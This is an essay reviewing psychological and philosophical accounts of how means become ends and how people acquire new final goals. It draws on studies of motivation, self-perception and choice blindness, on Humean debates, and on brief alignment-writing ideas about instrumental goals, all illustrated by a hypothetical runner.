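The regress stops if some values don't depend on a chosen goal. Molinaro and Collins accept that the body's needs determine the value of some goals, and O'Reilly and colleagues require every goal to include an outcome with emotional significance. If the runner innately likes warm looks from other people, she can choose to race because she expects the club to cheer. Once she is racing, reaching each kilometre marker rewards her, whether or not anyone is watching. So her reason for choosing the goal can differ from what keeps her going.

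A person might also pick a goal more or less at random and become motivated by engaging in it. This could explain a child's game, or even the man who parked in every space at his supermarket. But O'Reilly and colleagues hold that people are most selective when they choose a goal, so a random idea should rarely be adopted unless it takes very little effort to start. Trying one parking space takes far less effort than training for a marathon.

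The experiments with goal images can't show how people make this choice, because the researchers made it for them. The students had agreed to take part, on-screen instructions specified which image to want, and a block in the later experiments took about six minutes. Someone could acquire a goal in this way, be delighted to achieve it a couple of days later, and never think of it again.

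## How do means and past actions turn into ends?

The runner spent months running to lose weight, and two years later she was running for its own sake, a goal she did not get from an instruction on a screen. Psychologists have argued about this kind of change for more than a century. Robert Woodworth wrote in 1918 that hunger, sex or aggression may start an activity, but that the means then becomes "an object of interest on its own account".

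Gordon Allport (1937) built on Woodworth's idea in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*. He used the term "functional autonomy" for cases where a motive grew out of an earlier one but no longer depends on it. One of his examples is a former sailor who first went to sea to earn a living. He is now a wealthy banker and doesn't need the wages, but he longs for the sea as much as ever, or more.

### Motives that outlive their purpose

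Allport wanted to replace theories that traced every adult interest to a handful of instincts. William McDougall thought that a collector's enthusiasm for bric-a-brac came from the parental instinct. Allport thought people's motives were far too varied for this, and he collected evidence that new motives could persist without the ones that first produced them. Rats that had learned a habit while hungry often kept it up when they were full. Workers who had sped up for a special incentive kept working fast after it ended. In one study, an experimenter twice put collodion, an irritating liquid, on rats' ears. A month after the start, a microscope showed no trace of irritation, but the rats were still cleaning their ears a great deal.

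Behaviourists, who attributed behaviour to learned links between stimuli and responses, had two possible explanations for such cases. Something may still trigger or reward the old behaviour without anyone noticing. An angler whose best trips were on warm June days may feel like fishing whenever the city has similar weather. The sailor may miss the company, or enjoy telling bankers about storms. Alternatively, the motive may be fading too slowly to notice. Allport admitted that the report on the rats' ears left open whether the habit was permanent.

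The sailor is a poor test of these views because he is now a banker and never sails. Under the learning rule described earlier, the value of an activity falls only when someone does it and gets less than they expected, so he can't learn that sailing is no longer rewarding.

It would be more informative to see the sailor return to sea for several summers without wages, old friends or an admiring audience. His longing should weaken with each voyage if it came from learned value, but not if it was autonomous. A behaviourist could still attribute a lasting love of the sea to a reward nobody had thought of, such as the quiet, so the two sides would need to agree on a list of possible rewards before he sailed. The runner is a better case than the sailor because she has kept running since she reached her target weight, but she has also gained a club, some cheers and faster times since then, and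 these could be rewarding her running.

Another objection, from McDougall, was that if practice turns means into motives, the skills we have practised most should motivate us most. Yet hardly anyone goes out just to exercise their skill at walking. Allport accepted this and revised the theory. He argued that a skill motivates people only while they are still mastering it, which is why toddlers walk for the sake of walking and new drivers want to drive. Once the skill is automatic, people use it only as a means to other ends. Interests such as art, science and love last, he thought, because nobody ever completes them.

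This revision can explain why the runner might keep racing after her times level off, which learning progress could not easily explain. Suppose her best half-marathon has been 1:52 for three years, but she is sure she could run 1:49. On Allport's view, her interest should be as strong as ever because the task is unfinished.

Allport supported the revision with two findings from the 1920s, that people tend to resume interrupted tasks and that they remember them better than completed ones. A 2025 meta-analysis by Ghibellini and Meier found no memory advantage but did find a general tendency to resume, and Allport's argument depends mainly on that tendency. Still, returning to a half-finished puzzle is very different from loving a sport for thirty years.

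### Learning to like effort

Allport described the change from means to end more than he explained it. In *Learned Industriousness*, Eisenberger (1992) proposed a mechanism for one version of it. Hard work produces a recognisable sensation of effort. If reward regularly follows that sensation, the sensation itself becomes somewhat rewarding, as a light does when it regularly comes before food. Because effort feels similar in different activities, someone who has learned to like it in one may also work harder in another. If this happened to the runner, she should have become keener on difficult things in general, including Portuguese.

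Clay, Mlynski and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor*, tested this with 121 people. Participants did a 15-minute memory task and received between 1 and 60 cents after each block. In one group, the payment depended on how hard they were trying, which the researchers judged from heart activity, but participants didn't know this. In the other group, the payments were random. Everyone then chose the difficulty of their maths problems, from 1 to 5, knowing that they would get no more money and no feedback. Those paid for effort chose an average difficulty of 3.10, compared with 2.87 for those paid at random, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

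The researchers also ran five online versions, with 1,457 people in all, in which participants earned more for harder tasks. The difference was statistically significant in only two of the five, but it was significant when the results were combined. The effect is therefore probably real but small, and nobody checked whether it lasted beyond the session.

In a study of physical exercise, *An 8-week jump training did not boost effort value*, Stähler, Bieleke and colleagues (2026) assigned 62 young adults to a jumping programme or to their normal routine. The jumpers trained for about 15 minutes three times a week and reached 92 per cent of their maximum heart rate. Before and after the eight weeks, everyone rode an exercise bike and rated how much they liked exerting themselves, from −5 to +5. The training made no difference to these ratings or to how hard people chose to ride.

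The study didn't quite test Eisenberger's idea, because the researchers paid people for taking part rather than for trying hard. People might also have come to like jumping without that liking spreading to cycling. But the study shows that two months of hard exercise doesn't necessarily make people like effort. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) point out in *The Effort Paradox* that some people choose ultra-marathons because they are hard. If these people learned to like effort, they must have learned it from more than repetition.

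### When means fuse with ends

*A structural model of intrinsic motivation* (Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues, 2018) proposes that an activity becomes its own end to the degree that a person stops seeing it as separate from the goal it serves. The paper calls this means-ends fusion. Fusion should be stronger if the activity and the goal have often occurred together, if the activity serves only that goal, if the two resemble each other, and if the goal comes soon after the activity. The feelings people have on reaching the goal then carry over to the activity. *The structure of intrinsic motivation*, a review by two of the same researchers, Fishbach and Woolley, compares this to pigeons that become visibly excited while pecking for food, before any arrives.

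Delay is the easiest of these factors to test. In *It's about time* (Woolley and Fishbach, 2018), people found a task more interesting when they expected a bonus straight away than when they expected it later. In *Do Immediate External Rewards Really Enhance Intrinsic Motivation?* (2022), Liu, Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment by having 87 Chinese students read extracts from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations* and rate their interest on a seven-point scale. Interest averaged 5.15 among those who expected an extra 5 yuan immediately, 4.41 among those who expected it in three days, and 3.77 among those who expected no extra money.

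To test whether the students had mistaken pleasure about the money for interest in the book, Liu and colleagues had another 58 students come back three days later to read a second extract. By then, half had already received their bonus and the other half were about to receive it. If the money alone produced the interest, those still waiting should have been more interested, but their interest averaged 4.41, compared with 5.18 for those already paid. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), but it suggests that interest can outlast the reward that created it.

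Other experiments show that extra rewards can do the opposite. In 1973, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett promised some nursery-school children a "Good Player" award for drawing, which they already enjoyed. When the children could later choose what to do, those who were promised the award spent about half as much time drawing as those who had received no award or a surprise one. Fishbach and Woolley explain this as dilution, meaning that drawing's link with its original goal weakened because it now served a second one too. They also report that young children ate fewer carrots or crackers after hearing that the food would help them read or count. On their account, rewards do less damage in paid work because people expect them there.

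Fusion is much more likely to have produced the runner's love of running from rewards that come during a run or just afterwards, such as a chat with friends, a hot shower or the pleasure of overtaking someone. Weight loss is a weaker candidate because weight changes over weeks and dieting also serves that goal. If the more immediate rewards were responsible, running became an end because it brought her things she hadn't started running for.

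Some evidence from gyms suggests that immediate pleasure matters more than long-term purpose. According to Fishbach and Woolley, how much people liked their exercise predicted how long they spent on it, but how important they thought it was did not. People asked to choose the weight-lifting exercise they enjoyed most did around 50 per cent more repetitions than people asked to choose the most effective one. These studies show that people continue with activities they already enjoy, but they don't show the enjoyment developing.

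### Goals that nobody switches off

Alignment writers have recently asked whether instrumental and final goals are different kinds of thing. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, argue that they are. They imagine someone who cares only about baking a chocolate cake and has no cocoa. This person wouldn't mind if the oven melted after the cake was done, but if it melted while they were out buying cocoa, they couldn't bake. The goal of buying cocoa therefore comes with unstated limits, such as not ruining the oven or breaking the eggs, whereas the goal of baking the cake doesn't.

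A cook in a restaurant faces more of these limits, because each cake is a means to the success of the whole business. The cook has to leave some clean plates for the others and put the eggs back where they can find them. Wentworth and Lorell, who are mainly interested in AI, suggest building systems in which even the top-level goals have such limits, so that the systems would tend not to get in people's way.

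Their distinction fits one of the changes in the runner. When she ran to lose weight, she would not have eaten a second dinner afterwards, because that would have defeated the purpose. Now she eats more so that she can run faster. Her running still has limits, because she also cares about her calf and her parents, but the goal of losing weight no longer sets one. The cake example makes the contrast look sharper than it is in people, because the baker has only one final goal.

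Some alignment writers would replace the distinction between instrumental and final goals with a scale of how closely one process in the mind manages another. Suppose a process that wants caffeine decides on coffee and starts a second process to get some. The coffee machine is broken, so the first process decides on tea instead. If the second process were fully independent, it would keep trying to get the person to a café. To prevent this, the first process might restrict which options the second can consider, monitor it, or shut it down. A goal then looks instrumental if another process manages it closely, and final if no other process can shut it down.

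This suggests how a means could become an end. The process aimed at weight loss may have closely controlled the runner's running at first, then become inactive once she reached her target. If no other process took over, nothing would have signalled the running process to stop.

One objection is that making coffee feels more like working through a list of jobs than launching an agent. One person does all the planning, with a few other concerns interrupting if something is about to go wrong. People have limited insight into how their minds work, so this isn't strong evidence against a hidden agent. But a list could produce the same behaviour. Suppose each job has a note of the reason for doing it. The person crosses off "get coffee" after finding some tea, because the reason no longer applies. If the note is missing, or the person doesn't check it, the job stays on the list. A means could therefore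 become an end through forgetting, without any subagent escaping its manager.

Neither version explains why the orphaned goal still motivates anyone. "Buy stamps" may stay on a list for a year without anyone wanting stamps. Another problem is that most means never become ends. Many people work for the money for thirty years without coming to love the job, while others love something the first time they try it. Fusion at least suggests what makes the difference, because a job may bring nothing pleasant until payday.

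### Reading an aim into the past

In *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen proposes that people acquire many of their goals by interpreting what they have already done. The process has four steps.

1. Reflexes, drives and habits push a person's behaviour in certain directions, without any overall aim.
2. The person treats this behaviour as if a single sensible agent had produced it, and asks what that agent was trying to do.
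3. The person adopts the answer as a goal, and begins to pursue it more deliberately and effectively than before.
4. This produces new behaviour, which the person can interpret in turn.

The agent in the second step is fictitious, because nobody had that aim when the behaviour occurred. The same process can work on other people's behaviour, so a child might take a goal from what her parents seem to be trying to do.

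Benson-Tilsen suggests that people could come to fear death in this way. Genes can't easily specify the concept of death, but they can make people avoid pain, illness, being trapped and being alone. Death resembles an extreme form of all of these, so someone looking for a single aim behind their own behaviour might conclude that they were trying to stay alive. Evolution would then have given people an abstract goal without encoding it in their genes.

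The runner's case is simpler. She started running to lose weight, but over the following year she also picked hilly routes, wrote down her times and sped up whenever she saw someone ahead. Wanting to lose weight doesn't explain these choices well. If she wondered what sort of person would do all these things, "someone who wants to race" would be a good answer. Her sister had also run to lose weight, and had now lost it. That goal fully explained her sister's runs, so there was no need to infer another.

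### Which aim?

"Someone who wants to race" isn't the only good answer. She could have decided that she liked hills, or that she was trying to impress somebody. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges this gap, quoting a colleague's remark that "interpretation needs a criterion", and gives an awkward example. Babies take a special interest in snakes without seeming afraid of them, yet many adults are afraid. Perhaps children notice that they pay attention to snakes and infer that snakes must be dangerous, but that doesn't explain why they don't infer that snakes are good to eat. It also doesn't explain why few people grow up to fear faces, which babies also pay special attention to.

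Probability theory provides one possible criterion. Benson-Tilsen compares the process to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches behaviour and works out what reward would explain it. A common method uses Bayes' rule:

P(aim | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | aim) × P(aim)

An aim gets a high probability if it was plausible beforehand and makes the behaviour likely. Suppose the runner initially assigns a probability of 0.6 to losing weight, 0.2 to getting faster and 0.2 to being with people. She then notices that she has been eating a large breakfast and choosing the club's hilliest route. She thinks the probability of this behaviour would be 0.1 if her aim were weight loss, 0.6 if it were speed and 0.3 if it were company. Multiplying each aim's initial probability by the probability of the behaviour under that aim gives 0.06, 0.12 and 0.06. After rescaling so that they sum to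 1, getting faster has a probability of 0.5 and each of the others 0.25.

However, the calculation depends on which aims are listed, and the three here leave out "impress somebody". It also assumes that she pursues her aims fairly sensibly. The same breakfasts and hills would fit a woman who badly wants to be thin but is hopeless at dieting. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved more generally that an observer can't work out what an imperfect agent wants from its behaviour alone, even by preferring simpler explanations. The observer also needs assumptions about how the agent goes wrong.

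The third step also needs explaining, since "adopts the answer as a goal" nearly describes the whole ability that a model of goal acquisition is meant to explain. The experiments with goal images help by suggesting that once people have accepted a description of success, matching it can become rewarding within minutes. A researcher supplied the description in those experiments, but if Benson-Tilsen is right, people can also supply it themselves by describing what they seem to have been doing.

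Benson-Tilsen discusses several rival explanations, and some of them make different predictions about the runner.

- She may only be signalling, which here means trying to look like a racer. Both explanations predict that she will train hard when the club is watching. If she has really adopted the goal, she should also train hard in a hotel where nobody knows her.
- She may be imitating the club. In that case she should do what the other members do and little else. With a goal of her own, she should also find new ways to pursue it, such as hill sprints that nobody at the club has tried.
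- She may be relying on a cached plan, meaning that she carries on with what she started because switching all the time would be wasteful. Then she should stick to her Tuesday run even if cycling would make her faster.

Benson-Tilsen thinks the last of these may not be a rival. Evolution could have given people a set of narrow biases, such as a reluctance to abandon an investment, that together have much the same effect as a general search for aims.

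### From small signs to large ones

Benson-Tilsen's hypothesis resembles an older one, self-perception theory. Daryl Bem proposed that when people's inner feelings are weak or unclear, they work out their attitudes much as an observer would, from what they did and the circumstances. This fits the experiment described earlier, in which people wrote essays against their own opinions and then came to agree with what they had written. Bem's theory explains how someone who runs comes to believe that she likes running. Benson-Tilsen adds that she then uses this belief as a guide and runs more.

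Bem's theory also offers another explanation of the drawing experiment. Children who drew for an award could attribute their drawing to the award, so they had less reason to think that they liked it. Applied to the runner, the theory predicts when her wish to race should have appeared. While she was overweight, she could explain her running by her wish to lose weight. She would have needed another explanation only once she had reached her target and carried on running, so the wish to race should have appeared around then or later. Fusion would more likely have begun in her first enjoyable weeks. The two accounts also predict different results if an insurance company had paid her at the end of every run. On the fusion account, prompt payment might have made her like running more, provided that she saw it as something like a job. On Bem's account, she would have attributed her running to the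 payment, with no reason to infer that she liked it.

The best-known evidence that a small action can lead to a larger commitment comes from foot-in-the-door studies. In 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly sign reading "Drive Carefully" on their front lawns. Only 17 per cent of those with no earlier contact agreed, compared with 76 per cent of those whom a different person had asked two weeks earlier to display a three-inch sign about safe driving.

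Benson-Tilsen interprets such results as people deciding that an aim matters to them because they have already taken a step towards it. But about 48 per cent of people also agreed to the large sign when the earlier request was to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful, which was not a step towards road safety. They may have come to see themselves more broadly as people who help with public causes. Later studies found much weaker effects. A 1983 meta-analysis by Arthur Beaman and colleagues found a small average effect, and nearly half of the studies showed no effect or the opposite effect.

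### When a good deed becomes an excuse

Sometimes a step towards a goal makes people less likely to take another. When that step is a good deed that seems to excuse a worse one, psychologists call this moral licensing. In a 2009 study by Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues, people wrote a story about themselves using flattering, unflattering or neutral words, and then had the chance to give to charity. Those who used flattering words gave an average of $1.07, compared with $2.71 after neutral words and $5.30 after unflattering ones.

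Irene Blanken and colleagues later failed in three attempts to replicate this kind of result. Their 2015 meta-analysis of 91 licensing studies, with 7,397 participants, found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, though published studies tended to show larger effects than unpublished ones. So the evidence for licensing is not especially secure either, but it would be odd to ignore it while accepting the foot-in-the-door results.

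People may react differently depending on whether they see an action as a sign of commitment or as progress. Ayelet Fishbach and Ravi Dhar showed in 2005 that a sense of progress can lead people to act against their goal. They asked dieters to mark on a scale how far they were from their ideal weight. For some the scale ended at 25 pounds and for others at 5, so the same gap looked small on the first scale and large on the second. The dieters then chose between an apple and a chocolate bar. Among those who seemed close to their goal, 85 per cent chose the chocolate bar, compared with 58 per cent of the rest.

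After a hard Sunday run, the runner might therefore think "I must really care about this" and sign up for a race, or think "I've done my bit" and skip Tuesday. Benson-Tilsen's hypothesis covers the first thought, and could perhaps cover the second if she decides that her aim was merely to do enough exercise. But if it covers both, it can't predict which outcome will happen without a criterion for choosing between interpretations.

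### Defending choices they never made

In most of these studies people had actually performed the earlier action, so practice or a real preference might explain what they did next. Choice blindness experiments avoid this problem. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On 3 of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected face instead. People noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by praising an earring or a smile that only the rejected face had.

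The same group reported in 2014 that these mistakes affected later choices. When people saw the pairs again, they were more likely to choose a face they had originally rejected if the experimenters had presented it to them as their own choice. They hadn't preferred that face before or practised choosing it, but they had come to believe that they had chosen it.

A 2018 study led by Thomas Strandberg comes closest to testing whether interpretation itself makes a difference. In the first experiment, 140 people gave their opinions on political issues, and the researchers secretly switched some of the answers to the opposite side. Participants corrected only about half of these changes. Some participants only confirmed the altered answers, while others also gave reasons for them. When asked again later in the session and a week afterwards, both groups had moved towards the false answers, but the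 group that had given reasons had moved considerably further. A second experiment, with 232 people, found the same.

This supports the second and third steps of Benson-Tilsen's process, since people who explained an attitude they had never held came to hold it more strongly than people who merely accepted it. But the attitudes concerned taxes and strangers' faces, and people can change their minds about these without doing anything. Nobody has used this method to make someone act on a new goal, such as training for a half-marathon. We also learn little from it about how people choose between interpretations, because the researchers chose the false answer and participants only had to justify it.

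Other people often do something similar in everyday life. In 1975, Richard Miller, Philip Brickman and Diana Bolen had adults repeatedly tell one class of schoolchildren that they were tidy, and another class that they ought to be. The children told they were tidy dropped less litter, even after the adults stopped mentioning it. If the runner could equally well have been running hills and starting early for company, fitness or speed, it may have mattered a good deal that someone at the club introduced her as "our racer".

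## Can a person reason their way to a new final goal?

The explanations so far require little deliberate thought. The runner's wish to race may have grown out of small rewards, a forgotten means or a remark about "our racer". But she could also have asked herself whether racing was worth wanting. Philosophers disagree about whether such reasoning can produce a new final goal. They usually say "end" for a goal and "desire" for roughly what psychologists call a motive.

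### The Humean argument

The argument that a person can't reason their way to a new final goal goes back to David Hume, who wrote in 1739 that "Reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". We can set out the argument in three premises.

1. Reasoning about what to do only finds ways to get what a person already wants.
2. Nobody acts without a desire that moves them to.
3. Beliefs alone never produce a desire, however well a person reasons from them.

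It follows that any desire a person reaches by reasoning serves an older one. The runner could reason from wanting to be thin to going running, and from running to buying shoes. But the chain begins with something she wants without having reasoned her way to it.

In *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, Sinhababu (2008) defends a version with two claims. The first is that action requires a desire and a belief about means, but no other mental state. The second, labelled "Desire Out? Desire In!", is that reasoning can change a desire only if its premises include a desire. These claims require the runner to start from something she wants but, unlike Hume's first premise, leave open whether she can end up wanting something that isn't a means to it. Several of the accounts below rely on this possibility.

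Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) challenges the view that motivation requires an earlier desire. Nagel distinguished unmotivated desires, such as hunger, from motivated ones, which a person reaches by deliberating. Philippa Foot, who endorsed the argument, gave the example of a man who goes shopping today because he will otherwise be hungry tomorrow. We can say that he wants to avoid being hungry tomorrow, but on Nagel's view this is true simply because the thought of tomorrow's hunger moved him, so the desire need not have helped to cause the trip.

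Pigden, in *A Niggle at Nagel*, replies that this shows at most that one argument for the Humean view fails. Even if "he wanted to avoid hunger" follows from the description of his action, a real desire may still have caused the action. Similarly, the word "sunburn" implies that the sun was involved, but the sun still caused the burn.

The answer depends on what happens in the shopper's brain, not on the meaning of the word "want". Byrnes's model fits Hume's view, since a thought about tomorrow needs a positive valence before it leads to anything. Someone could build a machine with a rule that goes directly from "no food tomorrow" to "go shopping", but a Humean would probably call that rule a desire.

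The philosopher Michael Smith takes a position in between. As Sinhababu describes it, Smith accepts that every action needs a desire but thinks people can reason their way to desires that don't derive from older ones. They do this by trying to make their desires more coherent and forming beliefs about what they would want if they were fully rational. In a rational person, such a belief produces the desire. But the runner could stay in bed while sincerely believing that a fully rational version of herself would race. Smith can call her irrational, but a model would still need a process that gets from the belief to the desire.

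### Imagination as a kind of reasoning

In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams (1979) stays closer to Hume but gives reasoning a larger role than Hume does. He argues that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from motives they already have. In his example, taken from a Henry James story, Owen Wingrave's family insists that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. If nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist, Williams thinks that calling him irrational is bluff.

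However, a person's motives include loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional reaction as well as simple desires. Besides finding means, deliberation can work out how to fit two aims into one week, or what would make an evening entertaining. It can even add and remove desires, because someone who imagines an outcome in more detail may start or stop wanting it. The runner might picture the start line, the cold and the last mile and find that she wants to be there, while her sister might picture the same things and lose what little interest she had.

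A mechanistic model could include this process. In Byrnes's terms, the detailed picture gives the Thought Assessors much more to react to than the word "race" did. The drawback is that the boundary of reasoning becomes blurred. Williams accepts that nobody can draw a firm line between reasoning and a sudden inspiration or conversion, and considers this a strength of the theory. But then the runner, who thought it over, may differ only in degree from her neighbour, who saw a marathon on television and signed up the next day.

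### Making a vague goal specific

Some goals are too vague to act on. The runner can't decide what to do on Sunday just from the goal "stay active". Henry Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, argues that people can make such a goal specific without being arbitrary, by choosing the version that fits best with all their other goals. Richardson developed this into a full theory of how people can determine their goals rationally in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994).

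Suppose the runner has reached her target weight and still wants to stay active, have company and see her parents. The cycling club rides every Sunday, and she would have to swim alone. Racing in the autumn gives her company and leaves most Sundays free for her parents, so it fits best.

One objection is that the runner has only chosen a way to stay active. Schmidtz (2008) makes this point against a similar reading of Aristotle in *Choosing Ends*, arguing that we can deliberate about whether to run two miles without deliberating about whether to exercise. If so, she should be willing to switch to cycling if the club moved its rides to Saturday. If she refuses, racing has become a final goal, but not because it was the better fit.

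Richardson's account mainly supplies a standard for judging specific versions of a goal. A program could generate such versions and score how well each one fits, much as Davidson and colleagues' generator scores games. But its designer would have to decide how to weigh one aim against another, such as how many missed lunches a good race is worth.

### Learning what is worth wanting

Elijah Millgram thinks people can learn from experience what is worth wanting, much as they learn facts, and calls this practical induction. Millgram's dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, discusses attending to pleasure as a way to learn which things are desirable in themselves. On this view, the runner's enjoyment of a race is evidence that racing is worth doing.

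Suppose a friend talks a woman into running five races. She enjoys four of them and hates the fifth, when she has a stomach bug. She disregards the fifth race because she was ill, and concludes that racing is worth wanting. The simple learning rule would have lowered the value of racing after that day, whatever the cause. Reasoning therefore lets her discount an experience she can explain, which ordinary value learning does not. She can also extend her conclusion to a distance she has never run. A system that combined value learning with a causal model could do the same.

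A Humean would answer that she wanted enjoyment all along and has discovered that races provide it. Millgram can reply that she learns about the race from her enjoyment, but enjoyment isn't her goal. It is hard to tell from her behaviour which view is right, because on either view she will give up if she hates races for long enough.

Another problem is that her choices affect what she enjoys. Schmidtz imagines a chess grandmaster who finds chess supremely important partly because he is losing the ability to find anything else important. He would keep taking his enjoyment as evidence that he had chosen well, although he might have had a richer life with less chess. Similarly, after two years of declining dinners, the runner may find them dull because she no longer knows what her friends are talking about.

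### Wanting something to aim for

Schmidtz's account starts with Kate, a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life but wants a career. Schmidtz calls settling on a career a maieutic end (from the Greek for midwifery), a goal that a person achieves by acquiring other goals. When Kate decides to become a surgeon, she has achieved the goal of settling on a career and no longer needs to pursue it. She can then pursue surgery for its own sake.

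Schmidtz argues that people can choose a goal for one reason and pursue it for another. Someone who chose surgery in order to have a career could then pursue it for its own sake. Similarly, a young academic might cultivate a love of writing because it will help them get a job, and still want to write after they retire. Whether this happens is a question about human psychology, and the definitions of "means" and "end" can't rule it out.

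This fits the runner well. When she reached her target weight, she disliked having three mornings a week with nothing to aim for, so she looked for something to train for and settled on a race in October. That ended her search, so racing could no longer be a means to ending it. By contrast, if she had chosen racing to impress her colleagues, she would have had no reason to continue once she stopped caring what they thought.

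Schmidtz offers rough guidance for comparing possible goals. A goal should feel important, suit the person's talents and be difficult enough to hold their interest. For example, people who build model ships would lose interest if each ship took only a moment. If no option stands out, it can be rational to pick one and hope to grow into it.

The account still has to explain why anyone wants goals at all. Schmidtz suggests that people start with an innate drive to survive, which weakens unless they find something to live for. Once they do, survival also becomes a means to their new goals, so every goal in the resulting circle has a justification, including survival. Unlike the loop between goals and rewards that Molinaro and Collins described, this circle has a starting point outside it.

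But the general wish for something to live for doesn't disappear when Kate picks a career, so perhaps surgery is still a means of satisfying it. Schmidtz answers that someone could have so much to live for that they would turn down even a very attractive new project.

I think a more serious difficulty is that deciding to pursue something doesn't make a person care about it. The word "choose" could make this easy to miss, but Schmidtz addresses it.

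Schmidtz accepts that people often grow into a commitment step by step, as they do when they come to love someone. So reasoning may select racing, while rewards and habits make the person want to race. The selection step is easy to build. A program could have a slot for a long-term project, treat an empty slot as a problem to solve, and stop searching once it had filled the slot.

### Aiming at a value one can't yet see

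Kate had some idea of what a surgeon's life would offer. But people also pursue things before they can fully appreciate their value, as when someone tries to learn to love classical music. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this aspiration. Her *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017) contrasts it with self-cultivation, in which a person acquires skills or habits that serve values they already have.

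Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, starts from a dilemma. If a person's new values continue their old ones, the person hasn't really changed. If they don't, the change looks like something that happened to the person rather than something they did. Aspiration is supposed to be a way out. In Callard's *Proleptic Reasons*, the aspirant knows they don't yet appreciate the value properly, and this awareness is part of their reason for continuing to pursue it. A review of Callard's *Aspiration* in The Philosophers' Magazine contrasts this with taking a drug to reduce a craving. The drug changes a desire from outside, whereas the aspirant acquires a desire by doing what it would motivate.

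Suppose the older members of the runner's club talk about the beauty of a well-judged race, but she sees only people in pain. She suspects she is missing something, so she goes to the track on Wednesdays to find out what it is, and promises herself a fried breakfast afterwards. Callard argues that her reason for trying to find out isn't internal in Williams's sense, because learning to value something new is not a way of satisfying the values she already has.

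A sceptic could say that she admires the older members, is curious about what they see, and likes fried breakfasts. These ordinary motives seem enough to get her to the track. Callard could answer that they leave out the fact that she is trying to change what she values. That may describe her aim correctly, but it doesn't show that anything besides these motives is moving her.

It is harder for a mechanistic model to explain how the runner can tell that she is making progress. A young songbird learning to sing can compare its attempts with the whole song, which it has memorised. The runner has only a vague idea of what she is trying to appreciate, so she needs other people to correct her. Someone could build a learner that starts with a partial target and fills it in from a coach's corrections. Callard's theory doesn't describe such a learner, since it is mainly about what makes the pursuit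 rational.

### What a plan adds

Michael Bratman's work on planning helps explain what happens between choosing a goal and coming to care about it. On his account, an intention does more than a desire. When the runner decides to race in October, she settles what to do that weekend. She doesn't reconsider every morning, though she would if she broke her ankle. She also has to work out the details, such as how to prepare and which train to catch.

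If someone decides to run a race and trains three times a week for twenty weeks, that one decision produces sixty runs, each a new instrumental goal. She needn't feel a new desire for any of them. The decision also rules out conflicting plans, so when a friend suggests a trip on the weekend of the race, she says no without weighing the two again. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, contrast such a person with one who tries to work out the best option afresh in every situation.

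The main objection is known as bootstrapping. Suppose she entered the race on a whim and had no good reason to. If her intention now gives her a reason to spend £140 on shoes, she has created that reason just by deciding to run. One common answer is that rationality requires her to either buy the shoes or give up the race, without requiring either one in particular.

Bratman's account is the closest of these to a design. In 1988 he, David Israel and Martha Pollack published a plan-based architecture for artificial agents. The architecture generates subgoals rather than final goals, but a plan can still help a final goal to develop. The runner's plan keeps her running for twenty weeks, which gives her time to start enjoying the training.

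### Choosing to become someone else

The accounts so far let the runner judge a new goal by her other goals, her enjoyment or her wish for a project. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some choices undermine this kind of judgement. In standard decision theory, a person chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(A) = Σ p(S) × u(A, S)

Here p(S) is the probability that the world will be in state S if the person does A, and u(A, S) is how much they value the result.

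Paul (2019) gives the example of deciding whether to become a vampire, when nobody can know what it is like to be one without becoming one. Paul's main real-life example is becoming a parent. The formula has trouble with such experiences because the person doesn't know what the outcome will be like, and so can't work out u in advance. The experience may also change u, and then it isn't clear whether to use the old values or the new ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* recounts Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist, due to inherit a fortune, who tells his wife that if he ever loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

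Taking up racing is much less drastic, but it can raise the second problem. Suppose that in her first year, the runner rates a life with racing at 4 and a life without it at 6, because she values her Sundays. If she takes up racing, she will come to rate that life at 9. If she doesn't, her ratings will stay as they are. Racing goes against her old preferences, but if she races, she will be glad she did.

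Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, proposes adding up a person's present and future utilities, with a weight for each. If the runner gives her future self a weight of w and her present self 1 − w, a life with racing scores

4(1 − w) + 9w = 4 + 5w

and a life without it scores 6. She should therefore race if w is more than 0.4. If she doesn't know how she would come to feel, she can estimate it from what other people report, as long as they are similar to her.

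Pettigrew leaves open how to set the weights. A left-wing voter may want to give little weight to the right-wing views they might hold at sixty. But people who give little weight to any future self with different values will tend to stay as they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul replied in 2022 that the method treats a person's future self like someone else. The method also requires a common scale for the two selves. If the racer's 9 were worth only 5 on the beginner's scale, racing would score 4 + w, which can never reach 6.

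A program could easily use Pettigrew's formula once someone had supplied the weights and the scale. Paul questions whether such a choice can be rational, which doesn't rule out a mechanism that makes it. The runner could have chosen to race because of her old values, and racing could then have changed those values.

### Reasons and causes

Most of these accounts don't conflict with a mechanistic model, because they are about what justifies a goal rather than what causes someone to have it. A calculator's answer can be correct by the rules of arithmetic even though its circuits fully explain why it gave that answer. Similarly, racing could fit best with the runner's other goals, and ordinary learning could explain how she came to want to race.

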